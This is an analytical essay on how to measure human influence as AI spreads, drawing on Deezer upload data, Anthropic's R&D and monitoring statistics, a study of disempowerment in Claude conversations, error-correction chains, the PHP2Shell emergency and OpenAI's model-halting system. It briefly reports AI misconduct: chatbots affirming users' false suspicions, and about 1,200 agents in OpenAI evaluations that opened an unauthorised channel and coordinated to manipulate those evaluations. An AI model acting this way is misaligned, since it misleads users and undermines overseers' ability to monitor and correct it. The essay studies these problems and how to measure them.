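Data on AI-generated content is unusually good for music, because the French streaming service Deezer has run a detector on its uploads since early 2025. In April 2026, Deezer was receiving almost 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 44 percent of uploads, according to its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). By October the number was nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

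Over the same months, these tracks made up only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85 percent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means that bots played the tracks to collect royalties. If 85 percent are still fraudulent, only 15 to 45 of every 10,000 streams on Deezer are of AI tracks played by real listeners. AI music therefore accounts for over 50 percent of uploads and 1 to 3 percent of streams, but less than half a percent of streams if one counts only AI plays by real listeners.

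Kulveit and colleagues ask about *widely consumed* content, so plays are a better indicator than uploads. But the share of plays is low partly because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, and the company credits its own measures for the result. A service that recommended AI tracks freely might report a very different figure, so Deezer's is hard to generalise. Deezer's choice is also a small example of people steering an ecosystem.

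The detector is designed to flag tracks that are entirely AI-generated, so a song with an AI melody and a human singer counts as human, as does any AI track it misses. Listeners can't easily correct the count. In a Deezer-commissioned survey of 9,000 people, 97 percent failed to tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test. The indicator also doesn't measure who chooses the music, so someone who hears only human-made songs, all picked by an algorithm, would have an AI share of zero.

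### What adoption figures leave out

Most of these indicators measure how much AI is used, so they can't show whether people are losing influence. If two programmers let AI write all their code, one may finally build the product she wanted, while the other may no longer be able to understand or change the software his company runs on. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful augmentation from harmful displacement as an open research question.

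Development economists have met the same difficulty. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, describes programmes that raised the incomes of women entrepreneurs in Bangladesh, but men took control of the extra money. Anyone who measured only income would have concluded that the women had advanced. But handing over a decision is not always a loss. The International Food Policy Research Institute's *new working paper when is there power in not deciding* (2025) summarises a World Bank study of more than 1,800 adults in rural Kenya. Some of them left decisions to others because they trusted those people to respect their preferences, which the researchers count as a form of power.

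Anthropic's figures about its own work are a good test of the objection. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) draws on the filing for the company's stock-market listing and reports that Claude now writes 90 percent of its own code. According to the filing, Claude made over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Infobae's October report on the same filing adds that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

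Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines of code a day without AI in 2024, and now produces 4,500 a day with Claude. If Claude writes just over 90 percent, the engineer still writes nearly 450 lines, more than four times as many as before. If Claude writes 99 percent, the engineer writes 45, fewer than half as many. Both cases fit "over 90 percent", so we can't tell from that figure whether people write more or less code than they used to. The figure is an even weaker measure of influence, because an engineer who decides what to build and reviews the result may determine more of the outcome than one who typed every line.

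Anthropic's estimate for research bears more directly on human influence. In September 2026, the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) gives the details. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

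By this estimate, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The share is over 90 percent if it also includes work on which people and Claude collaborate, and zero if it includes only work Claude does with no human involvement. The 26 percent figure therefore needs a definition of "led" alongside it.

Unlike a count of lines, the scale distinguishes leading from helping, but it doesn't show how substantial the supervision is. Anthropic also published some evidence on this. In August its agents made over a billion decisions, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Another monitor flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000 of those flagged.

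People at Anthropic therefore have little direct influence over individual actions. They may still have a great deal of influence over the direction of research, since somebody chooses the projects and can stop them. Measuring that influence would require knowing how often a research lead changes their mind about a project and whether the work then changes too, which neither the 26 percent nor the monitoring figures cover. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also objects to any "fraction of work done by AIs" because having AI changes what work a company does. If a lab runs a thousand extra experiments only because they have become cheap, the AI share rises even though no person has given up a task.

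### 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied what happens to people when they use AI, rather than how much they use it. Their study, published in January 2026, covers 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Under one definition, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or act against their values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking the economy above wildlife when they really feel otherwise, or draft a public comment for them that does not express their view.

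This definition concerns what actually happens to people, whereas decisiveness and the power to reach goals concern what they are able to do. Someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but has not been disempowered. Even a prisoner can be empowered, by seeing their situation clearly and acting on their own values within it. Defining disempowerment this way makes it easier to look for in a conversation, but a society of people with very little freedom would also score well if they saw their situation clearly and acted on their own values.

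Transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls both the prescription and much of what the patient understands about their illness. This creates the potential for harm even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest. *Reality distortion potential* arises when an AI could lead a user to false beliefs, and is severe when, for example, the AI confirms a delusion about a government plot. *Value judgement distortion potential* arises when a user hands moral judgements to the AI, and is severe when the user does so systematically. *Action distortion potential* arises when a user largely delegates value-laden actions, such as deciding what to write to a partner, and is severe when the user outsources many decisions in different parts of life.

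The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of potential. It also rated four factors that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

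| What the classifier flagged | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | about 0.3% |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their values | 0.018% |
| Any moderate or severe potential, in talk about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in talk about health or about society and culture | about 5% each |
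| The same, in software development | under 1% |

Severe potential of each kind occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for reality distortion. The overall severe rate again depends on which conversations are counted, because software development makes up around 40 percent of them and contributes few cases. If half of those software conversations moved to a separate coding tool, the overall rate would rise by up to a quarter, even if the remaining conversations did not change.

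The AI rarely made things up outright. In the typical case of reality distortion, a user brought a suspicion, the AI agreed emphatically, and the user built on the answer. These cases were most often about what other people were thinking. In cases of action distortion, the AI often wrote complete messages for users to send, and some users later regretted sending them ("it wasn't me"). Sharma and colleagues found no sign in this sample that anyone's value judgements had actually become distorted, but they note that people seldom return to a chatbot to report such a change. For this reason, they think their rates of actual harm are probably too low.

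The classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human rating more than 95 percent of the time, but this is a weak test on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe", so the result provides little evidence about accuracy on the rare severe cases. The initial screening also removed about a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating the rates as precise.

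Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers studied trends using over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The proportion with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Users also brought up more personal subjects, but this can't explain the whole rise, because rates went up within those subjects too.

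The increase came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it happened gradually over several months, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any model. Users may have become more willing to reveal that they were vulnerable. The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. For example, if better models leave people with fewer technical failures to complain about, personal conversations will make up more of the rated sample even if they are no more common overall.

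Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and this held for all three kinds. Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their values, probably because those users often knew it and said so. Approval is therefore a poor proxy for influence, and training for approval could make disempowerment worse. The researchers also tested a model of the kind developers use to score answers during training, and found that choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change the rate of disempowering answers.

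### From one transcript to a society

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether a user went on to ask a friend, ignored the advice or came back fifty times that month. They also had no data on other companies' chatbots, which attract different users and respond differently to the same request.

A larger gap would remain even with perfect records of every conversation, because a method that looks for something wrong in each one can entirely miss a loss of control that builds up across them. Suppose all fifteen members of a city council separately ask the same chatbot to summarise a planning proposal. Each summary is accurate, each councillor understands it, and each votes according to their values, so all fifteen transcripts would be rated "none". Yet all fifteen councillors rely on the same system to select which facts to leave out, and a change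 to that system could shift every vote at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes humanity's loss of control as a gradual accumulation of local delegations, many of them rational.

Sharma and colleagues do not present their measure as one of society-wide influence, but they suggest a link. In their account, people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams are more efficient, they could win important work even if the people in them systematically act against their own values. Testing this would require comparing the work of such teams with that of people working alone, and transcripts do not provide that comparison.

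### Asking people

Researchers can ask users directly whether AI has given them more control over their lives. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (July 2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues did this with 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. Participants kept video diaries and gave interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices between April and July 2025. Google funded the study.

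Participants most often reported feeling more able to shape their lives. They described gains in getting tasks done, thinking clearly, handling emotions and dealing with other people. They were less likely to report gains in dealing with large systems and institutions, and generally did not feel that AI helped them influence the labour market, government or the technology itself. One German participant spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society. This is the most useful result for measuring an ecosystem because it suggests that individual and collective influence can diverge, and that a survey has to ask about each.

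These are perceived gains, and Beacock and colleagues say some may be illusory. Users also continued to feel in control after serious failures. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly promised her an investor presentation, then failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting, but she had no intention of giving the chatbot up. People with unstable lives reported the largest gains. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with similarly vulnerable users were more likely to show disempowerment, so the same person might seem strongly empowered in an interview but at risk in a transcript. The study covered 51 heavy users and had no comparison group, so it can't show which assessment is correct.

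Development researchers have used self-reports for longer and are familiar with their problems. According to J-PAL's *A Practical Guide to Measuring Women’s and Girls’ Empowerment in Impact Evaluations* (2018), researchers rarely observe decisions directly, and answers about empowerment are prone to reporting bias. It is also hard to learn what people want when they have absorbed society's views about what they should want. Self-reports can miss distorted beliefs for a similar reason. Most of the users in the Claude.ai study who had adopted false beliefs still held them, and would presumably have told an interviewer that the chatbot had helped them see the truth.

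### Testing people

A test can avoid some of these problems by asking people to predict what a system will do. Someone who can't predict this may be able to affect the system, but can't reliably steer it toward the result they want. Raw accuracy is misleading, because if a lending model approves 80 of 100 files, an officer who always guesses "approve" is right 80 times. A fairer score measures improvement over that baseline. An officer who is right 90 times makes 10 errors instead of 20, and so scores 50%. Prediction is still only part of influence, since an officer may predict the model's decisions accurately and have no power to change them.

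The override rate is the proportion of an AI's recommendations that people reject or change. Many companies could compute it from existing logs, but very different people can have the same rate. Suppose three officers at one of the ten lenders each review 1,000 recommendations and override 20 of them.

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Override rate | Errors caught |
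|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 100% |
| Officer 2 | 200 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 10% |
| Officer 3 | 200 | 4 | 16 | 2% | 2% |

Three officers who review AI recommendations could override them equally often. The first catches every error of a good model, the second misses most errors of a bad one, and the third overrides at random, perhaps because her manager expects to see some overrides. Telling them apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong.

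Field data from software development show the same ambiguity. Anthropic studied people using Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks for permission before each action. New users let it run without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with around 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. People therefore seem to supervise less as they gain experience if supervision is measured by approvals, but more if it is measured by interruptions. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each step and intervene when something goes wrong.

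This is plausible, but some interruptions are not overrides. About 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 percent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped Claude because they had enough help to continue alone. A falling interruption rate can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

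Among agents built by outside developers, 73 percent of actions appeared to involve a human in some way. The figure was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for complex ones, which give a reviewer more to understand. Claude judged each action on its own, and could not tell whether a person checked the work afterwards or whether the person it counted as involved was paying attention.

Planted cases can test an officer's judgement even when no one knows which of the recommendations she reviews are wrong. A tester adds recommendations known to be wrong to her normal work and counts how many she rejects. The tester also needs sound recommendations for comparison, because an officer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. If she rejects 8 of 20 bad recommendations and 2 of 20 good ones, her rates are 40 and 10 percent, and the 30-point difference measures how well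 she tells them apart. If she rejected 40 percent of both, the difference would be zero. In practice the samples need to be larger, since 8 out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 22 to 61 percent.

The method works only where somebody knows the right answer, which is more common with loan applications than with foreign policy. It also tends to cover mistakes that testers can easily invent. An officer may spot an error but keep quiet because she fears being blamed for a delay, so the test should record both what she noticed and what happened to the file.

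Where the tester plants the cases matters as much as how many there are. If the cases go only into the files that reach the officers at the ten lenders, an attentive officer will do well. But if the tester submits twenty creditworthy applicants whom the model is known to refuse, no officer will open their files, and the catch rate will be zero however carefully the officers read.

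## The ability to find and correct errors collectively

The creditworthy applicants whom model A refuses could still get loans if someone later noticed and corrected the mistake. A sector that reliably corrects such mistakes can function with imperfect AI systems, because people don't depend on the systems being right the first time.

Collective correction has five steps. People detect an error, contest it, decide on a remedy and carry it out, and then the organisation learns from the error by changing whatever caused it. The person harmed by the error is often the one who has to contest it, and only someone with the necessary authority can decide on a remedy.

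Collective correction differs from *corrigibility*, which in AI safety usually means that a single AI system accepts correction, for example by letting its operators retrain it or shut it down. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) compares the usual training on ratings with dividing the system into modules that compete for computing resources, so that misbehaving leaves a module worse off than behaving well. Either method could work perfectly without helping the refused applicants, because somebody would still have to tell model A's supplier which refusals were wrong before it could correct them.

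Correction capacity also differs from a low error rate. Suppose one lender's model makes ten mistakes a day and staff correct each one after two days, so about 20 mistakes are uncorrected at any time. Another lender's model makes one mistake a day, but staff take 60 days to correct each one, so about 60 are uncorrected. If every uncorrected mistake does the same harm per day, total harm is proportional to the error rate multiplied by the average time to correction, and the model that makes fewer mistakes does three times as much harm.

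In July 2026, Kasneci and Kasneci argued that the most consequential failure of AI safety may be the erosion of people's ability to find and correct errors, rather than a single catastrophic output. In their view, mistakes still happen in safety-critical fields, but these fields stay safe because people can report mistakes, challenge them and recover from them. AI could weaken all of this, partly because its answers are right often enough that people check them less than they should. Reviewers may remain in the process but lose the time or authority to disagree. AI-written text may also make up more of the sources that people would use to check an answer. More errors would then go uncorrected, so even a modest error rate could do serious damage.

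Kasneci and Kasneci offer a framework but do not estimate how far any of this has gone. AI can also find errors that people miss, so it could improve correction overall in one sector and weaken it in another. Finding out requires measuring each step of the chain separately.

### Authority and a fallback

Detecting an error achieves little if nobody who controls the system has to respond. Tran uses the term *authoritative corrigibility* for an institution's capacity to connect a well-supported challenge to a decision that can change practice. This requires a way to record the evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned answer that others can review, and the practical power to act on it. An advisory panel lacks authoritative corrigibility if its findings never reach the people who control the contract. An institution that investigates a complaint and decides to keep its AI system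 can still have this capacity, as long as it documents its reasons and can revisit the decision.

Tran illustrates the idea with two imaginary hospitals. At the first, an oversight committee can order staff to suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to provide the service without it. At the second, switching systems would be technically easy, but no responsible body has to consider complaints. An auditor who checked only formal powers would pass the first hospital. But if its system were faulty, the committee would have to choose between keeping it and stopping the service, and might reasonably keep it.

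That hospital lacks *retained option value*, Tran's term for the practical ability to change course after committing to a technology. Good evidence of it includes a tested migration to another system, a funded continuity plan and staff who still have the necessary skills. A list of other suppliers or a contractual right to leave is weaker evidence. Keeping options open costs money, and an institution may never need them, so past corrections are a poor guide to its ability to correct errors. A hospital can have an excellent way to correct errors that no incident has yet required, while another may have changed suppliers only because the price went up.

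Tran found that OECD, IMF and World Bank indicators for the United States, China and France largely did not measure correction or feasible exit.

### Correction among AI agents

AI agents increasingly check and build on one another's work, so some steps may involve no people. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes rules for populations of such agents, using research by AI agents as the main example. Publication would be provisional, and agents would earn rewards for replicating or successfully challenging results as well as for producing new ones. The record would show separately whether a result was published and whether it still stands, and would link each correction to later work that relied on the result. Editors would have to record their reasons, and authors could appeal to an independent reviewer.

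The links matter because agents work quickly. Suppose three new papers build on a false one in the first week, three more build on each of those in the second, and so on. After four weeks, 120 papers depend on the error, and a note attached to the original would correct none of them.

Törnberg acknowledges that rewards can produce superficial reviews and collusion, and that an appeal may repeat the original bias unless it is independent. Agents can also interfere with detection. He recounts how, in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations found an unauthorised way to communicate and organised efforts to manipulate them.

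The rules are hypotheses so far. Törnberg suggests testing them by running matched populations of agents under different rules and comparing the results. He also describes MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that applies five of his seven principles. Correction would be unusually easy to measure in such a journal, because researchers could insert a false result and record how long it took an agent to challenge it and how many dependent papers the correction reached.

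### Turning the chain into measures

The success rates of the first four steps multiply, so most errors can go uncorrected even when each step usually succeeds. If each step succeeds for 80 percent of the errors that reach it, then out of 100 errors, people detect 80, contest 64, decide on a remedy for about 51 and carry it out for about 41, leaving about 59 uncorrected.

Because the success rates multiply, improving the weakest step also helps most. If people detect only 10 percent of errors and the other three steps each succeed 95 percent of the time, 8.6 percent of errors get corrected. Perfecting those three steps would raise this only to 10 percent, while doubling detection would raise it to 17 percent. Learning is different because it reduces future errors but doesn't help people already harmed by earlier ones.

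Five measures cover most of the chain:

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | Errors found, as a share of all errors | Nobody has a list of the errors they missed |
| Time to remedy | Time from the error to a working remedy | The average may leave out errors that nobody ever fixed |
| Wrong decisions reversed | Reversals of wrong decisions, as a share of all wrong decisions | A reversal may come too late to help |
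| Working appeals | Share of affected people who can get a reasoned answer from someone able to overturn the decision | An appeal form may exist but lead nowhere |
| Rehearsed fallback | Date of the last rehearsal and how much of the service continued | A written plan may never have met real conditions |

Leaving out errors that nobody fixed can badly distort the time to remedy. If people correct 41 percent of errors after ten days and the rest last a year, the average is ten days for corrected errors but about 220 days for all errors. Correcting the same errors in five days would cut the overall average by only two days, while perfecting one of the four steps that each succeed 80 percent of the time would cut it by 36.

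Suppose model A, which six of the ten lenders use, wrongly refuses 50 of the 1,000 applicants at each of the six, for a total of 300 wrong refusals. Because the officers never open these files, a chain that relies on the officers corrects none of the refusals, however good its later steps are.

The applicants might notice, but they know only their own finances, not the model's reasons. Being refused by all six lenders may even convince an applicant that the fault is hers. Suppose the lenders open an appeals desk. Of the 50 wrongly refused applicants, 20 suspect a mistake and ten appeal. Eight appeals reach an officer who can overrule the model, and six people get loans. The lenders can truthfully report that 60 percent of appeals succeeded, although only 12 percent of the 50 got a loan this way. The model will also keep refusing similar applicants unless someone reports the six cases to its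 supplier, who could then fix it for all six lenders.

A supervisor might prefer to suspend model A, but each of the six lenders would then have 1,000 applications to screen by hand. Two officers per lender, each reading 20 files a day, would need 25 working days. Much like the hospital committee, the supervisor would have clear power to stop the system, but using it would cause this delay.

### Food aid: detection and correction varied separately

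The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Starting in October 2027, a 2025 law will require states to pay part of the cost of benefits if overpayments and underpayments together reach 6 percent of the total. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses federal records to simulate whether checks before payment could keep states below that threshold.

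In the simulation, an AI system compares the documents in a case with what the caseworker entered, and flags discrepancies for a human reviewer. It flags 80 percent of the errors it is able to detect, and reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors it flags. Together they therefore correct 64 percent of detectable errors. In a combined method, reviewers check the flags and then search the unflagged cases, starting with those that a statistical model rates as most risky. Chohlas-Wood varied detection and correction one at a time for the 26 states and the District of Columbia that started at or above 6 percent:

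| AI detection | Human correction | Detectable errors corrected through flags | Below 6% with AI flags only | Below 6% with combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 19 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| 60% | 80% | 48% | 17 | 25 |
| 80% | 60% | 48% | 17 | 24 |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 21 | 27 |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 21 | 27 |

With AI flags alone, these totals depend only on the product of the detection and correction rates, so it doesn't matter which step is weaker. In the combined method, weak correction does slightly more damage, because a reviewer may still find an error in the later search if the AI didn't flag the case, but nobody looks at a case again after a reviewer fails to correct a flagged error. A backup for one step therefore protects only against failures of that step.

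The kinds of error that AI could detect mattered more than how reliably it detected them. Flags alone brought 14 of the 27 below the threshold when Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI could detect a narrow range of errors, and all 27 when the range was broad. In the main version, better flagging can't catch income from a job that the applicant never disclosed, because nothing in the file points to it.

Searching risky cases without flags also typically took about seven times as much staff time to reach the threshold as the combined method. All these results depend on assumed success rates, and Chohlas-Wood considers it an open question whether AI can find SNAP errors reliably enough in practice.

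### The PHP emergency of October 2026

A real and much larger repair took place in October 2026, when developers fixed two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. PHP is ordinary software, but Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, counts the emergency among those caused by "AI-discovered flaws". Thousands of independent organisations had to install the fixes before attackers could exploit the flaws.

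*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) gives most of the dates for the more widely discussed flaw. The earliest entry comes from *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026), and the attack date comes from an Amazon report quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About two years earlier | A small team of maintainers knows of the problem |
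| 27 August 2026 | Researchers' findings lead to a security advisory |
| 25 September | Developers propose a fix |
| 17 October | Amazon detects an attempted attack |
| 20 October | News of the flaws leaks |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fix |

The remedy came one day after the leak, four days after the first known attack, 55 days after the advisory, and about two years after maintainers first knew of the problem. The one-day figure measures how quickly people responded under pressure, while the two-year figure shows that detection had not led to a remedy. Repair times are comparable only when they are measured from the same starting point.

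The end point is just as uncertain, because a fix repairs nothing until people install it. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that website operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that many servers ran outdated versions, and PHP issued fixes only for versions 8.2 to 8.5. A release can also help attackers find the flaw. *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (UT Austin RSOC, 2026) reports that attackers were using a flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, about 90 minutes after WordPress issued an emergency fix that July.

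For this reason, the people who knew about the PHP flaws had agreed to keep quiet until Thursday 22 October. The agreement broke down in several places, and PHP moved its release a day earlier. Chainguard, a company, shipped fixes before the agreed time, and its chief executive cited reports of attacks as the reason. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports did not hold up and that the decision was wrong. A company that acts early may protect its own customers while exposing everyone else, so its time to remedy can shorten while the ecosystem's lengthens.

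Bad advice also spread in the rush to respond. Daubois found that the most widely repeated temporary measure, switching off one PHP setting, applied only to the other flaw. None of the articles he read mentioned the measure that the official advisory put first for the flaw in question. A count of actions taken would have included operators who quickly followed the popular advice, even though they were still exposed.

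### What 35 seconds covers

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the jobs running on models across the company's research infrastructure and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, a far shorter time. If the control system fails, model output stops too, so an outage doesn't leave the models running unsupervised.

The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop a job. Detection and authorisation come before that, and either can take much longer. If the decision comes six hours after an alert, the job stops six hours and 35 seconds after the alert. In *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, Olivier (2026) notes that an earlier alert at OpenAI had not led to the expected stop.

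The figure also covers only one company's research jobs, and their operator can see them all and has the authority to stop them. No such operator exists for the ten lenders or the world's PHP servers. Stopping a model also doesn't reverse what it has already done.

### Errors that nobody has counted

The number of corrections rises when people get better at finding errors, but also when systems make more of them. If lenders corrected 40 wrong refusals last month, that is excellent out of 50 but poor out of 400. A falling number is equally ambiguous, and Tran warns that apparent success may mean only that relevant evidence never entered the record. Calculating a detection rate requires the total number of errors, including those that nobody found.

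Outsiders can sometimes look for errors directly. In spring 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing web hosting, and the monitoring group Shadowserver counted internet addresses that had probably been compromised. webhosting.today (2026) reports that the count fell from 44,000 on 30 April to about 2,000 on 4 May. Wrongly refused borrowers would be much harder to count, because nothing about them is visible from outside.

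Random audits are the more general solution. Each month, state auditors re-examine a random sample of SNAP cases and interview the recipients again, whether or not anyone suspects a mistake. Because the sample is random, they can use it to estimate the total error. But the sample includes only households that receive benefits, so it leaves out people the state wrongly turned away, who are in the same position as the applicants model A refused. An audit of lending decisions would need to include refusals, and lenders would need to grant some loans they would otherwise refuse, so that they could learn whether those borrowers repaid.

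Two separate searches can also be used to estimate how many errors were missed. Suppose one team finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's errors. If it also found half of all errors, there are 60 in total, and ten are on neither list. This works only if the teams miss errors independently. If both search with the same AI model, they might share 28 errors instead of 20. The estimated total would fall to about 43, of which they have found 42, so they would seem to have found nearly every error even if the model had caused both to miss many of the same ones.

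### Reversals that make things worse

A high reversal rate can also hide damage, because reviewers sometimes overturn decisions that were right. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and a review reverses 80 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones. It corrects 160 errors and creates 490, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 200 to 530. Only about a quarter of the reversals were justified, and a faster review would have added the new errors sooner. A report on reversals should give both the share of reversals that were justified and the share of errors that were corrected.

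The SNAP simulation leaves most of this out. A false flag in the simulation takes five minutes of a reviewer's time, but Chohlas-Wood notes that real false flags could delay payments or lead to burdensome requests for more documents.

A mistaken reversal matters less if people can undo it. During the PHP emergency, some operators took their websites offline until they could install the fix, and Irei asks whether the industry overreacted. An operator can put a website back online the next day but can't recall stolen customer data, so risking an unnecessary shutdown may be reasonable if it could prevent a theft. Suspending a hospital system is harder to justify if it would interrupt treatment.

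The rule that harm grows steadily with time also may not hold when harm becomes irreversible at a deadline. If a borrower needs a loan by Friday to buy a house, correcting an error on Thursday fixes nearly everything, while correcting it on Monday may fix nothing. An average time to remedy doesn't show whether corrections came before or after such deadlines. Recording how many corrections arrived in time to help is more informative.

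### Rehearsing a correction

Planting a known number of errors among the cases a reviewer checks can show what share of them the reviewer catches. Drills can test the whole chain in the same way. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend both, and also suggest checking afterwards whether reviewers could actually change outcomes.

At the ten lenders, a tester could submit applications for 20 people whom model A is known to refuse wrongly, then appeal each refusal. The tester would record who received a reason, who reached an officer able to overrule the model, who got a loan offer and how long each step took. The tester could submit similar applications a month later to find out whether anyone had learned from the appeals. The lenders could also switch model A off for a day and count how many applications their officers processed, which would be better evidence than a written plan that they have a working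 fallback.

Like planted cases, drills are biased towards errors that are easy to invent, and staff may work harder on a case that looks like a test. Authority is the hardest step to rehearse. Tran points out that someone with the power to act may know about the evidence and still choose not to respond. No drill can show whether a lender's directors would admit that its model has wrongly refused real customers for two years, because that could cost the lender a great deal, while approving 20 test loans costs almost nothing.

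## How alike AI systems are, and why the answer depends on the baseline

Two teams that use the same AI model to search for errors will miss many of the same ones. Different models can cause the same problem if they behave alike, so anyone who uses one AI system to check another needs to know how similar their mistakes are. Most studies find them very similar. But judging whether they are *too* similar requires knowing how much unrelated systems would agree, and researchers disagree about that.

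### Suppliers, outputs and errors

Diversity can refer to suppliers, outputs or errors. Supplier diversity depends on which companies make the systems and which components those systems share. Output diversity is how much the systems' answers vary, including on tasks with no correct answer. Error diversity is how much their mistakes differ. If five companies sold lending models that all refused the same creditworthy applicants, the sector would have diverse suppliers but no error diversity.

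Economists usually measure supplier concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. It is 1 if one supplier has the whole market and 0.1 if ten suppliers have equal shares. At the ten lenders, models A, B and C screen 60, 30 and 10 percent of applications, so the index is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers, here about 2.2. If B is a tuned copy of A, the shares become 90 and 10 percent, the index rises to 0.82 and the equivalent number falls to 1.2.

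The index treats any two models as either identical or entirely separate. But a tuned copy of model A would still decide some cases differently, and models with no known connection can be nearly identical. Using data from a public leaderboard, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, and a supervisor counting suppliers would have counted them separately.

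Studies of output diversity often use people as the baseline. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found 85,334 different words in reviews written by people, and between 15,778 and 21,059 in reviews by an OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-instruct, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that several models agreed with one another more than human readers did on a task with no correct answer. Sameness is a loss in itself in fiction or design, but in lending or medicine it matters mainly when the shared answer is wrong, so most measurements for those fields concern errors.

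### Wrong answers that match

Kim and colleagues measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They left out correct answers because two accurate models will agree on most of those. The data came from two leaderboards. The one on the AI platform Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

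A HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that each chose a wrong option at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60 percent of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, which lowers the rate expected by chance to 12.7 percent, but the average pair matched 42.3 percent of the time.

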